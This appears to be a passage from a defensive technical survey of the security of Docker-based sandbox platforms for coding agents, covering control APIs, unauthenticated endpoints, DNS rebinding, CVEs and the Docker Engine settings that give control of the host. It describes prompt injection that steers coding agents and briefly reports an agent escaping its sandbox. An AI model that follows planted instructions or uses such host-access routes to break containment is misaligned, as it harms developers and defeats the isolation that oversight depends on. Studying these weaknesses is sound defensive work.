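# Security of Docker-based sandbox platforms for coding agents: control APIs, credential mounts and preset environments

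## How the platforms are built and what they must protect

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. It reads and edits a project's files, runs commands, and uses the results to choose its next step. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. These agents normally ask for permission before many of their actions, so a developer who wants to leave one working for an hour has to turn these requests off. To limit the risk, sandbox platforms confine the agent, and any code it runs, in a container or a small virtual machine. They also provide an interface through which people and programs can start, enter and delete these environments.

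No platform confines an agent completely, because the agent needs the project's files, a network connection and an account with a model provider. Much of the security question concerns the access that platforms deliberately allow for these needs.

Many developers seem to run coding agents without a sandbox. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports a survey of 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Fewer than 40 percent of those 68 ran their agents in a sandbox. The respondents came from a professional network, a Zurich startup community and a university course, and Prasakis treats the figure as an informal signal.

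### From client to sandbox

A container is a group of ordinary processes that the kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps apart from the rest of the machine. Docker's documentation on engine security describes the two Linux features that do this. Namespaces give the processes their own view of files, network and other processes. Control groups limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic they can use. A container shares the host's kernel. It starts from an image, a stored file system that typically holds some operating system tools, a programming language and the agent. Anyone can publish an image, so starting a container may mean running software that a stranger put together.

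Docker Engine is the background program that downloads images and runs containers. On an ordinary installation it has root privileges, meaning unrestricted rights over the machine, and it accepts requests through an HTTP interface. Local programs reach that interface through the Docker socket, a special file whose permissions determine who may open it. A program with access to the socket can request a bind mount, which makes a host directory or file visible at a path inside a container. The Engine can mount any host path, including the top-level directory of the file system, so access to the Docker socket amounts to root access on the host.

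A sandbox platform built on Docker places one more program in front of the Engine. A launch then runs as follows:

1. The client, which may be a command-line tool, a browser page or a script, sends an HTTP request to the platform's control API and describes the environment it wants.
2. The control daemon, the host process that answers this API, reads the request, fills in missing values from a preset (a stored description of an environment) and decides whether to go ahead.
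3. The daemon translates the result into orders for Docker Engine and sends them through the Docker socket.
4. The Engine fetches the image if the host lacks it, creates the container, attaches the bind mounts, sets the environment variables and publishes the ports.
5. The agent starts inside the sandbox. The client returns to the control API whenever it wants to open a terminal, run another command or delete the sandbox.

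At the fourth step, the Engine has no information about who made the request at the first. It carries out the request because it came from a process that could open the socket. The control daemon is therefore the only place to check what a particular client may request. According to Docker's documentation, anyone who creates containers from a web server through an API should be "even more careful than usual with parameter checking".

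Some platforms replace the container with a microVM, a virtual machine with its own kernel and very few virtual devices. It starts quickly for a virtual machine. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* reports that Firecracker, the microVM software behind Amazon's Lambda service, starts one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. Code that defeats the kernel inside a microVM must still get through the virtualisation layer, which designers generally consider the stronger barrier. A microVM can also run a private Docker Engine, so an agent can build images and start containers without any contact with the host's engine.

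### Three designs

The simplest platforms wrap ordinary Docker. TextCortex's *Claude Code Sandbox* (2025), an open-source tool that its makers label alpha, is one example. When the developer runs a single command in a Git repository, the tool creates a new branch, starts a container in which Claude Code runs with permission prompts turned off, and opens a browser-based terminal on port 3456 of the developer's machine. It also searches the host for credentials and forwards what it finds: Anthropic API keys, Claude Code credentials from the macOS keychain, Amazon and Google cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and the Git configuration. A configuration file, stored in the repository by default, specifies the image, extra mounts, environment variables and setup commands.

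TextCortex's README describes credentials as "mounted read-only" in one place and login files as copied into the container in another. A June 2025 commit message in its repository mentions copying the Claude configuration directory, so at least that directory is probably copied. The difference hardly affects the risk of theft, because code in the sandbox can read the credentials either way. An inconsistency about pushes matters more in practice. TextCortex promises that all changes need the user's explicit approval before a push, but it also documents a setting that pushes branches automatically after each commit, and a command-line option to disable it.

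The wrapper approach is still in use. pixel365's *agbx*, a newer tool for Claude Code and Codex, mounts the current project read-write and keeps each provider's login state in one host directory that all projects share.

Docker's own product, Docker Sandboxes, instead uses a local daemon called sandboxd to start a microVM for each sandbox. Rivet's *We Reverse-Engineered Docker Sandbox's Undocumented MicroVM API* (2026) is an early outside description. In February 2026 Rivet, a software company, found an HTTP API on a Unix socket (a local endpoint, like the Docker socket). Its three operations were list, create and destroy. The create request contained only an agent name and a workspace directory, and the reply included the location of a Docker socket belonging only to the new virtual machine.

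That version was part of the Docker Desktop application, and Docker has since deprecated the integration in favour of a standalone program, sbx. In release notes from May 2026, Docker announced a new API with a formal specification for the sandboxd daemon and moved its command-line client onto it, which made the daemon "the single source of truth for all sandbox operations". Other software can also use sandboxd, as the third-party library *sbx go sdk* does by connecting to the daemon's local socket. Running every operation through one process gives the designers a single place for checks, but it also makes access to that process more valuable.

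The agent can do what it likes inside the virtual machine, including act as administrator. Docker's description of the product's security model lists what crosses the boundary. The most obvious item is the workspace directory, where the agent edits the developer's real files in the default mode. According to Docker's *Architecture*, the directory keeps its absolute path so that error messages refer to locations that exist on the host. Since version 0.42.0, a developer can also create a sandbox with no host workspace. Outgoing connections pass through a proxy on the host, which adds API keys to approved requests so that the keys stay outside the sandbox. Unlike the TextCortex tool, the sandbox does not pick up the user's personal Claude settings from the home directory, according to Docker's *Claude Code*. Less visible crossings include a host-side store of agent skills (reusable instructions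 and scripts), a connection to the developer's SSH agent, which signs logins with private keys, and a gateway to MCP servers. These servers are programs that give an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol. A local MCP server runs on the host with host permissions, and Docker advises users to treat it as a trusted part of the host.

Daytona sells the third design, a hosted service. According to Daytona's *Architecture*, a REST API authenticates each client request, and a sandbox manager assigns the sandbox to a runner, a machine that holds many sandboxes. The runner polls the API for jobs and carries them out. A daemon inside each sandbox exposes a second API for files, Git, commands and terminals. Web traffic goes through a separate proxy, which picks the destination from the port and sandbox identifier in the host name. A client can therefore reach a sandbox by several routes,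 and each needs its own check on who is calling.

In a hosted service, the host is the runner. A sandbox cannot reach the developer's laptop, only what the developer uploads, but other sandboxes on the same runner may belong to strangers. Daytona controls access by organisation, and every sandbox, stored image and storage volume belongs to one. Several sandboxes can attach the same volume read-write at the same time. Under Daytona's *Bring Your Own Compute (BYOC)*, the customer supplies the runner machines, so the host is again the customer's own hardware. Daytona moved its code into private repositories in June 2026, as Prasakis notes, so outsiders can no longer compare the current code with the documentation.

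The choice of control API is largely independent of the choice of barrier around the agent. According to NVIDIA's *Manage Sandboxes*, clients of its OpenShell platform create and delete sandboxes through the same gateway API whether the platform uses Docker, Podman, Kubernetes or a microVM to run them. Even a strong barrier does not stop the wrong client from calling the API.

### Misled agents and confused deputies

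An agent inside the sandbox can act against its user even if the platform has no flaw, usually because of prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, traces the problem to how developers build on language models. They put their own instructions and untrusted content into one prompt, then treat the model's answer as though a firm boundary separated the two. The model has no such boundary and predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, so an instruction planted in the content can steer the result. Coding agents routinely read untrusted content, such as READMEs, bug reports and library documentation.

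Deliberate prompt injections appear to be rare, at least on the code-hosting site GitHub. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that the site hides from human readers but agents receive. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, about one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted a maintainer's own triage, review or testing agent, and one in five named that agent's real tools or output fields, so those attackers had evidently read the project's workflow first. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19 percent of them. The search excluded visible instructions and everything outside GitHub, so its count is a lower bound on the attacks agents encounter.

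Attacks appear much more likely to succeed once a poisoned file is in the repository. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) measured how often such files steered agents during routine requests to prepare an environment or run tests. With the baseline wording, the attack success rate ranged from 5.6 percent for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 to 51.3 percent for Codex with GPT-5.4. Newer models have since replaced both, and the exact rates will have changed. Still, a platform that depends on the agent's refusal for safety would be relying on a defense that failed in about half the trials of one common task.

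Designers respond with defences that do not depend on the agent's motive. Anthropic's guide lists both model error and prompt injection as sources of unintended actions. Prasakis goes further and treats the agent as an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox, whatever the reason for its behaviour. Prasakis also cites a case in which an OpenAI agent system left its sandbox and reached another company's systems.

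The control daemon has a related weakness known as the confused deputy problem, in which a caller gets a program with greater authority to misuse that authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user gave it the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to specify whether to use its own authority or the user's for each file.

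A control daemon that can open the Docker socket has root-equivalent power over the host, and its clients supply the names of host directories to mount. A client may therefore be able to use the daemon's power to reach directories it could not open itself. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) documents this problem in OpenClaw, which runs agents in Docker containers. OpenClaw's sandbox code used to pass configured bind mounts to Docker unchecked. Anyone able to influence that configuration, for example through a malicious plugin, could obtain a mount that gave the sandbox control of the Docker Engine and therefore the host. The fix added a check that refuses dangerous host paths.

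David C applies the same idea to the language model, calling it an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer can repair a daemon because its rules about paths and callers are ordinary code. Hardy's own solution was to have the caller pass the authority to use a file along with its name. Nobody knows how to repair a model in this way, so David C recommends fixed, non-model safeguards that limit what the whole system can do, on the assumption that an attacker may at some point direct every tool the model can call.

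### Attackers and assets

The platforms must protect five assets. The first is the host's files. Even read access to these can do damage, because project directories often contain passwords in settings files. The second is credentials. Code in the sandbox may steal a key, or it may use one without reading it, as when it requests a signature from the developer's SSH agent. The third is host execution, which means running code on the host itself, outside the sandbox. The fourth is other sandboxes, which hold other projects and sometimes other people's work. The fifth is the integrity of the code, which the developer will later run, merge or ship.

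| Attacker | Where the attacker acts | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile code or a misled agent | Inside the sandbox, with full privileges there | Host files, credentials, host execution, a way into other sandboxes, hidden changes to the code |
| Another local process or user | On the host, under the same account or a different one | Use of the control API to gain files, credentials or host execution beyond its own rights |
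| A web page | In the developer's browser, which can send requests to local addresses | Commands in a sandbox, its credentials, or a new sandbox with access to host files |
| A network client | On the same network or the internet, at an exposed control API or published port | Control of sandboxes, the services inside them and, through the API, the host |
| Another tenant | In a different account on the same hosted service | Other customers' code, credentials, volumes and sandboxes |
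| The author of a preset | Upstream, before the launch, in a file or image that the developer chooses | Commands during setup, generous mounts and credentials, altered code |

The rows that apply depend on the design. For example, a tool that one person runs on a laptop has no other tenants. The web page matters where an interface listens on a local network port, as TextCortex's does, because a browser can contact that port on behalf of any site the developer visits. Docker moved the Engine's interface from a local port to a Unix socket in version 0.5.2 because web pages could send forged requests to the port.

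A preset's author may have more direct access to the host than the agent does. In Docker Sandboxes, packages called kits run their install commands as root inside the virtual machine, and Docker by default accepts kits only from its own registry, Docker Hub. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, environment files can also declare commands that run on the host with the developer's privileges, after sbx has displayed them and the developer has approved them.

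An attacker inside the sandbox may not need to break out of it. If the workspace is writable, hostile code can change a build file or a Git hook (a script that Git runs at certain events), which the developer may then run on the host. Docker warns that changes to hooks do not appear in an ordinary Git diff. Network access needs separate attention, because even if the sandbox fully protects the host, code inside it can still send the project's contents to any destination the network rules allow.

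### An example launch request

In a hypothetical example of these exposures, Dana, a developer who maintains an online shop, asks a local platform for a sandbox where an agent will repair the checkout page. The client sends six fields to the control API.

| Field | Value in Dana's request | Host resource it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Preset | `web-app` | The host's store of images, plus every mount, permission and command that the preset brings with it |
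| Workspace | `/home/dana/shop`, read-write | The project directory, including scripts and settings that Dana's own tools later execute |
| Mounts | `/home/dana/test-data`, read-only | Any further host path that the request names and the control daemon is able to open |
| Credentials | `github`, `model-provider` | Login files, the keychain or the SSH agent on the host, and the remote accounts behind them |
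| Environment variables | `NODE_ENV`, `DATABASE_URL` | Values from the caller or from a settings file on the host, which may contain passwords |
| Ports | `3000` | A listening port on the host, and so a path from outside into the sandbox |

Real platforms differ in what the user supplies. The TextCortex configuration file has entries for the image, mounts, environment variables and setup commands, and the tool finds credentials by itself. NVIDIA's OpenShell accepts an image, environment variables, files to upload and ports to forward. On Daytona, the runner could not use a path such as `/home/dana/shop`, so Dana would have to bring the code in through Git or an upload. The API that Rivet described took only an agent name and a workspace.

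A short request is easier to check, but it does not necessarily expose less of the host, because the daemon fills in the missing values. If `web-app` contains its own mounts and credentials, Dana could leave those fields empty and still share them. `DATABASE_URL` looks like plain configuration, but database addresses commonly include a user name and password, and on OpenShell every process in the sandbox can read a variable set at creation. The mount field most resembles Hardy's compiler, because Dana names the path but, on a platform that wraps ordinary Docker, the Engine opens it with root privileges. A request for another user's home directory would therefore succeed unless the control daemon refused it.

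## Who can reach the control API

A control daemon that checks every path in a request must also verify who sent it. Several daemons have accepted connections from anyone, so the address they listened on was the only limit on who could use them.

### Four places to listen

A network server waits for connections at an address and a port number. On a developer's machine, a control API usually listens in one of four places.

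| Where the API listens | Who can open a connection |
|---|---|
| The loopback address (`127.0.0.1`, usually called localhost) | Any process on the host, under any account, and web pages in a browser on the host, within limits that the browser sets |
| All interfaces (`0.0.0.0`) | The same callers, plus other devices on the network and, as a rule, containers |
| An address on a Docker bridge | Processes on the host and containers on that bridge, including sandboxes |
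| A Unix socket | Processes whose account the file's permissions admit, root, and any container with the socket mounted inside it |

Loopback connections never leave the machine. A container on an ordinary Docker network has its own loopback address, so it cannot use the host's directly. However, Docker provides a special host name that lets containers reach services on the host.

Listening on all interfaces is often an oversight. According to *Local Server Security Best Practices*, a guide by the developer sapphi-red, a Node.js server accepts connections on every address of the machine unless the programmer specifies one. Without that setting, any device on the same Wi-Fi network can connect.

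A Docker bridge is a virtual switch that connects containers to each other and to the host. Docker warns that a firewall may block other machines from the Engine's API but still let containers reach it. This gap is serious for a sandbox platform because hostile code is most likely to run in its containers.

A Unix socket has no network address at all, so a web page has no means of opening it.

### Why "only on localhost" is not authentication

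A loopback address shows only that a connection began on the same machine, so identifying the caller still requires authentication. The caller could be a browser, editor extension or package installer that the developer is also running there.

Before version 1.0.216, the open-source coding agent OpenCode automatically started an HTTP server that required no credentials. Any local process could use the server to run shell commands with the user's privileges. So could any website, because the server's cross-origin settings allowed browsers to send it requests from other sites. The open vulnerability database OSV lists the flaw under the public identifier CVE-2026-22812 and rates its severity 8.8 out of 10 (*CVE-2026-22812*, 2026). The flaw mainly benefited websites and processes running under other accounts, since a program already running under the developer's account could run commands anyway.

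Under browsers' same-origin policy, a script from one origin should not be able to read data from another. GitHub's *DNS rebinding attacks explained* defines an origin as the combination of protocol, host name and port, so a page on a news site and a control API on a local port have different origins.

A server can relax the policy through cross-origin resource sharing (CORS), by sending a header that lists the origins allowed to read its responses. If the server allows every origin, any page the developer visits can read those responses. In *Localhost dangers*, GitHub's Security Lab counts CORS problems among the most common vulnerability types it finds and attributes them to developers who write unnecessarily broad rules or get the logic wrong.

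Even with a strict CORS setting, the browser often only stops a page from reading the response, and the request still reaches the server. If the API creates and deletes sandboxes, that request alone may do damage. The sapphi-red guide recommends checking `Sec-Fetch-Site`, a header the browser sets to show whether a request came from another site, and refusing cross-site requests before they change anything.

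Browser-based terminals commonly use WebSockets, which are long-lived, two-way connections. The same-origin policy does not cover them, so the server has to compare the `Origin` header, which names the page's origin, with a list of permitted origins. According to *Local Server Security Best Practices*, the web development tool webpack-dev-server had a flaw in this check because it accepted any origin whose host was an IP address, and an attacker can serve a page from such an address.

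Origin checks also fail when untrusted code runs on the permitted origin. A second flaw in OpenCode, described in GitLab's *CVE-2026-22813* (2026), let a malicious website run its own script inside OpenCode's local web interface. The script could then run commands on the machine, and an origin check would not have stopped it because its requests came from OpenCode's own address.

OpenCode fixed the first flaw long before it made a password mandatory. In August 2026, seven months after the disclosure, its *Server* documentation described a server that listened on loopback and accepted extra browser origins only if the user listed them, but the password was still optional. As of December 2026, its *Web* documentation describes a server that generates a password by default.

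### DNS rebinding and the Host header

DNS rebinding lets attackers get around the same-origin policy by changing the network address that a domain name resolves to. The name first resolves to the attacker's server, which delivers a web page, and later to the loopback address. The browser compares origins by name, not address, so it treats the local server as part of the attacker's site and lets the page read the responses. CORS settings do not prevent this, because the browser does not treat the requests as cross-origin.

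GitHub notes that DNS rebinding fails against HTTPS services because the local server's certificate does not match the attacker's domain. The attacker also does not get the user's login cookies for the local service, so a server with proper authentication remains protected. Tools exist to automate the attack, although many people dismiss it because several layers of DNS caching make it unreliable.

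A server can detect rebinding from the `Host` header, which contains the host name from the requested URL. In a rebound request this is the attacker's domain, so a server that accepts only a few expected names will reject it. Rebinding can't affect requests that use an IP address, because the browser does no DNS lookup for them.

The official TypeScript kit for building MCP servers has made this check by default since version 1.24.0, and the Python kit since 1.23.0, according to tianpan.co's *The MCP Server Your Team Forgot Was Running with Prod Credentials* (2026), a post on a personal blog. Projects pinned to older versions remain exposed. This matters to sandbox users too, since local MCP servers run on the host.

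An `Origin` check can fail to stop DNS rebinding if it relies on an unchecked `Host` header. In *Reject non-loopback Host headers for loopback web servers*, the developer petrmarinec reported this problem in Google's Agent Development Kit. The kit's web server derived its own origin from `Host` and compared it with `Origin`. In a rebinding attack, both headers contain the attacker's domain, so they match. The proposed change makes a server that listens on loopback reject any `Host` value that is not a loopback name.

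Even a correct `Host` check is reliable only for requests from browsers, which set the header themselves and don't let a page change it. Any other program can send whatever value it likes. OSV's *CVE-2026-82533* (2026) attributes an authentication flaw in DeepSeek Harness's local control API to reliance on this header. Version 0.1.2-alpha.1 fixed the flaw.

Browser makers have started to address the problem with a permission prompt that appears when a public website tries to contact a loopback or local address, as described in MDN's *Local network access*. Chrome 142 and Edge 143 introduced such prompts, according to Esri's *What to know about new permission prompt for Google Chrome 142* (2025). Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) announced a gradual rollout in desktop Firefox from version 151 to 153.

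Browsers extended their local network protections to WebSockets later, so browser-based terminals that use them were not covered at first. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (February 2026) set out the plan to include WebSockets in Chrome's protections, and Linuxiac's *Firefox 154 Adds WebSocket Local Network Protection and New AI Controls* reports the same change in Firefox.

The browser rules behind these prompts should also make rebinding harder. Rebinding depends on pages loaded over plain HTTP, and according to MDN, all local requests from such pages fail without the user seeing a prompt. However, GitHub found bypasses on Linux and macOS in browsers that had adopted a draft of the specification. A user can also click "allow", and the prompts don't affect programs other than browsers. An API designer can treat the prompts as a second layer of protection, but the API still needs its own authentication.

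### Sandboxes open to the network

In 2026, vulnerability databases added entries for four agent projects because each had an interface that let anyone on the network run commands without credentials.

FastGPT, a platform for building AI agents, had a security flaw in its agent-sandbox component. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42302* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, traces the flaw to a startup script that launched code-server, a browser-based code editor, with authentication turned off and listening on all network interfaces. Anyone who could reach the port could take full control of the sandbox. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8. OSV's *CVE-2026-42302* (2026) lists the affected versions as 4.14.10 up to the fix in 4.14.13.

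Cua's computer-server, which lets agents operate a desktop, listened on all interfaces by default and skipped authentication if an environment variable was unset. OSV's *CVE-2026-86121* (2026) lists the consequences as arbitrary commands, reading and writing of files, and interactive terminals. It gives a severity score of 9.3 and names 0.3.42 as the fixed version. The variable was meant to hold a container's name, so a server started outside a container was probably the most likely to run without authentication, and an attacker's commands would then have run directly on the machine. A safer server would refuse to start if the variable were unset.

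AutoAgent ran a command server inside its container that listened on all interfaces and executed as root any command it received. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86124* (2026), an attacker could also reach the host's workspace directories through bind mounts, so the container did not protect the project's files. The flaw is scored 9.3 on the assumption that it causes no harm beyond the vulnerable component, which is hard to reconcile with access to the host's directories. The record lists every version up to a particular commit as affected and lists no fixed release. Until there is one, users have to block the port themselves.

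Ruflo coordinates Claude Code and Codex agents. Before version 3.16.3, its default Docker deployment exposed an unauthenticated MCP bridge, a service that forwards tool requests. According to the US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2026-59726* (2026), an attacker on the network could open a shell in the bridge's container, read the API keys for model providers, and plant false entries in the store Ruflo's agents learn from. Those entries could keep influencing agents after the developer closed the port and replaced the keys. The database entry also classifies the flaw as an overly permissive cross-domain policy, so web pages may also have been able to reach the bridge.

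A server inside a container often has to listen on all interfaces, because clients outside the container cannot reach it on the container's loopback address. OpenCode tells Docker users to configure its server this way. A Docker port mapping normally accepts connections on every host interface unless the user specifies an address. Other containers on the same bridge can connect even without a mapping. The server should therefore require a password even if its developers expect only local use.

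### Routes from inside the sandbox

A sandbox that can reach the Engine's API can bypass the control daemon and all its checks.

From version 4.25 until the fix in 4.44.3, Docker Desktop, Docker's application for developers' computers, let Linux containers reach the Engine API over Docker's internal subnet without authentication. These containers could control other containers, create new ones and manage images. In some configurations, such as Windows with the WSL backend (Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows), they could also mount the host's drive with the privileges of the user running Docker Desktop. *CVE-2025-9074 (GCVE-0-2025-9074)* (2025), published by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reproduces the full record of the vulnerability, including its severity score of 9.3. The US cybersecurity agency CISA noted within a week that a proof of concept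 existed.

The flaw was present whether or not users had turned on Enhanced Container Isolation, a hardening feature, or the option to expose the Engine API on a local port. Users who had left the port option off had good reason to think that the API had no network interface.

An unauthenticated caller can also reach a control API through a proxy that adds its own credentials to the request. Arcane is a web interface for managing Docker, and its manager forwards requests to helper programs on other machines. According to vuln.today's *CVE-2026-23944* (2026), versions before 1.13.2 forwarded these requests before checking whether the caller had logged in. The manager attached its own secret token, which proves its identity to the remote helper, so an unauthenticated caller could list containers, stream logs and use other remote operations. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

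The manager is another confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. The remote helper authenticated its caller, but the token proved only that the request came from the manager. A second password at the remote end would not have helped if the manager had attached it too. Version 1.13.2 fixed the flaw.

### What works

For a tool used by one person on one machine, the best starting point is a Unix socket that only that person's account can open. On a shared machine, the socket's permissions must not give access to more users than intended. For remote clients, Docker offers SSH or TLS (the encryption behind HTTPS), and Docker Engine now will not start if it is configured to expose the API over a network without TLS.

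A socket restricted to one account keeps out web pages, other devices and other ordinary accounts, but not other programs the developer runs, because they run under the same account. A token stored in the developer's home directory adds little protection against these programs, which can usually read the file.

The client should also check who owns the socket before it sends anything. According to Docker, Docker Sandboxes clients on Unix systems have verified since version 0.51.0 that the daemon's socket belongs to their own account. Without this check, another user who placed a socket at the expected path could receive Dana's requests, including any password in `DATABASE_URL`, and return false answers.

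Some platforms need a network port, for example because they have a browser interface. A request to that port should pass the following checks before the daemon acts on it or forwards it:

1. The daemon compares the `Host` header with a short list of expected names, which stops DNS rebinding.
2. For requests from browsers, it compares `Origin` with a list of exact origins, including for WebSockets, and refuses cross-site requests that would change something.
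3. It requires a token that the platform generated, even on loopback. Each client has its own, so the developer can withdraw one without disturbing the rest.
4. It looks up what that token permits and refuses everything else.

The first two checks apply only to browsers, while the third covers every client. Completing all three before forwarding any request matters more than their order. Arcane forwarded requests before it had completed them all.

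OpenCode's current design covers part of this list. A browser signs in through a single-use link that expires after five minutes, then receives a session that lasts 30 days. Other HTTP clients all use a fixed user name and one shared password, so the server cannot tell them apart by their credentials. Changing the password ends every browser session at once, which is useful after a theft but less convenient for someone who wants to remove a single device.

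The fourth check allows people and sandboxes to have different credentials. Code inside a sandbox sometimes has a legitimate reason to contact the platform, such as publishing a port for a web page it has just built. If the sandbox holds the developer's token for this, hostile code can use the token to request another sandbox with broader mounts. A sandbox's credential should therefore allow only a few operations, and only on that sandbox.

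In version 0.51.0 of Docker Sandboxes, kits (its environment packages) could request a loopback port if they had the necessary permission, and the user had to approve each request within 45 seconds. In version 0.53.0, a kit whose permission waives approval can get an automatically assigned port without a prompt, and the port closes when the sandbox stops. Fixed port numbers still need approval. Developers get fewer interruptions, but local processes, and in some cases web pages, can reach whatever the sandbox serves on that port.

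The sandbox should have no route to the control API unless the platform deliberately provides a limited one. The platform should not mount the Docker socket or let the API listen on the bridge, and its network rules should block the host's own addresses. A microVM with a private engine removes the usual reason for mounting the socket. Given the Docker Desktop flaw, the platform's developers should check for a route from inside a running sandbox as well as read the configuration.

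### Access that outlives its withdrawal

Developers often open access temporarily. For example, a developer might publish port 3000 so that a colleague can look at a checkout page, then unpublish it an hour later. Two platforms had flaws in how they closed access.

Daytona users can make a sandbox's preview, a web address for a service running inside it, public or private. From version 0.101.0 until 0.184.0, a preview could remain open to anyone for up to an hour after its owner made it private. OSV's *CVE-2026-54321* (2026) attributes this to a cached copy of the visibility setting, which Daytona did not discard when the setting changed. The vulnerability has a severity score of 7.0. An attacker would have needed to know the address and use it within the hour, but anyone who had opened the preview while it was public already had the address.

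In Docker Sandboxes, a service could become reachable again after a user had closed its port. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes*, a list of the product's vulnerabilities, describes the flaw under CVE-2026-126330. When a user removed an automatically assigned port, the daemon closed the port but kept the original request to publish it. A later port change or sandbox restart could then publish the service again, on a new port and without notice. The severity score is only 2.4 because the service returned on its original address, which is loopback by default. The exposure would have been greater for a user who had published the service to the whole network. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.53.0.

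Daytona and Docker Sandboxes each stored the same decision in two places and updated only one. Daytona's error lasted only until the cached copy expired, but the one in Docker Sandboxes could reappear days later, when nobody was likely to check. Developers running an older version should list the published ports again after every restart.

Some tools are also designed so that turning off access doesn't fully withdraw the user's permission. Docker Sandboxes has a setting that lets Claude Code inside a sandbox use the developer's Chrome browser. Docker says that turning it off blocks new connections, but the user has to end existing browser sessions to revoke active access. OpenCode asks for confirmation before it first makes a server reachable from the internet. According to OpenCode, later runs of the same command skip the question, even if the user has turned remote access off in the meantime,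 though the server still requires its password.

### Two repairs in Docker Sandboxes

In November 2026, Docker Sandboxes made two changes to local access, one of them to clone mode. In this mode, the agent works on a copy of the repository, and the developer fetches its commits through a Git remote, a named link to another copy. Before version 0.54.0, the remote used a local TCP port without authentication. It now uses the daemon's socket, which only the developer's account can open.

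Some Git clients ignore the setting the new method depends on, so Docker kept the old port as an option. Docker warns that turning it on exposes the repository and its history to other local accounts. Sandboxes that use the new method also can't publish port 9418, the standard port for Git's own protocol, presumably to keep anyone from reopening the old route by accident. Existing sandboxes get the new configuration the next time they start.

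The second fix concerns the directories where the daemon keeps its sockets and settings. Before version 0.53.0, Docker Sandboxes reused existing directories without checking who owned them. According to stack.watch, if someone ran the program as root while an environment variable pointed to a location that another user controlled, that user could substitute sockets and configuration that the root process trusted, and might then run commands as root. Stack.watch lists the flaw, which affected Linux and macOS, as CVE-2026-126329 with a score of 7.3.

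The attack required the program to be launched with elevated privileges in a misleading environment. That combination is unusual, so the attack was probably a greater risk on shared servers than on Dana's laptop. Version 0.54.0 limited the attack further. When root runs the program on a Unix system, it now ignores inherited settings for these locations and uses root's registered home directory. Ordinary users can still choose their own paths.

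## How a launch request becomes an action on the host

Once the control daemon has accepted Dana as a caller, it translates her six fields into a request for Docker Engine. The Engine can do far more than those fields cover. According to GitHub's *swagger.yaml*, an older version of the Engine API's formal definition, the API can do everything the Docker command-line client can. A daemon that holds the Docker socket can therefore do all of it too.

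### Dana's request in the Engine's terms

On a platform that wraps ordinary Docker, the daemon asks the Engine to create a container and then to start it. pkg.go.dev's *container* (2026) shows that the create request has three parts. `Config` holds settings that mean the same on any machine, such as the image, environment variables and the command to run. `HostConfig` holds settings that depend on the host, including mounts, devices and privileges. `NetworkingConfig` attaches the container to networks. Most of the dangerous settings are in `HostConfig`. It has 70 fields according to MetaCPAN's *API::Docker::Type::HostConfig*, which documents a Perl library generated from Docker's own definition.

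For Dana's request, the daemon looks up `web-app` and copies its image name into `Image`. Her project directory becomes an entry in `Binds` with the host path, the path inside the container and the option `rw`. The test data becomes a second entry with the option `ro`. Depending on the platform, `github` and `model-provider` become bind mounts of login files or variables in `Env`, next to `NODE_ENV` and `DATABASE_URL`. Port 3000 goes into `PortBindings`. The remaining fields keep their defaults unless the preset or the daemon sets them.

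The table below assumes that the client can choose each value freely and that the Engine runs as root.

| What the client controls | Engine setting | Does it give control of the host? |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace, extra mounts, login files | `Binds`, `Mounts` | Yes. The top-level directory or the Docker socket is enough. |
| Privileged mode | `Privileged` | Yes. |
| Extra capabilities | `CapAdd` | Some do, such as the right to load kernel modules. Others, such as the right to use low port numbers, do not. |
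| Devices | `Devices` | Yes, if the device is the host's disk. |
| Network mode | `NetworkMode` | Not directly. Host mode lets the sandbox reach services on the host's loopback address, possibly including the control API. |
| Process view | `PidMode` | Not directly. Host mode makes the host's processes visible in the sandbox. |
| Security profiles | `SecurityOpt`, `MaskedPaths`, `ReadonlyPaths` | Not directly. Weaker profiles remove obstacles for code that attacks the kernel. |
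| Image | `Image` | No, but it determines which code runs in the sandbox. |
| Environment variables | `Env` | No, but the values may include passwords. |
| Ports | `PortBindings` | No, but they open a way into the sandbox. |

A mount string in `Binds` can begin with either a host path or the name of a Docker volume, and the Engine distinguishes them by their form. The mount is writable unless its string includes `ro`, so a daemon that omitted `ro` for Dana's test data would give the sandbox write access without any error. The `Mounts` field is safer to generate because it keeps the type, source, target and read-only flag as separate values. A third field, `VolumesFrom`, mounts another container's volumes, so a request can obtain stored data without containing a path.

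MetaCPAN says privileged mode "gives the container full access to the host". Red Hat considers this a common confusion. It says the option tells the engine to start the container without further security restrictions, and that a container under a rootless engine still has only the rights of the user who launched it. MetaCPAN's description is close enough for an ordinary installation, where the engine has root. On a developer's laptop, a rootless engine would protect the operating system but leave the developer's own files and keys exposed.

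Linux divides root's power into capabilities. Docker grants containers only a short list of them by default, so root inside a container normally cannot load kernel modules. A client that can add capabilities can remove such restrictions one by one.

The daemon also has to check requests made after launch. When Dana opens a terminal, the daemon sends the Engine a request to run a new command in the existing container. This request has its own `Privileged`, `User` and `Env` fields. If a platform refused privileged sandboxes but forwarded these fields unchecked, the client could still gain many of the same privileges.

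Under the older API definition, the Engine ignores any request property it does not recognise, so a misspelled hardening option has no effect and causes no error. A daemon can catch this by inspecting the new container and comparing its settings with the intended ones.

### What a caller can get the daemon to do

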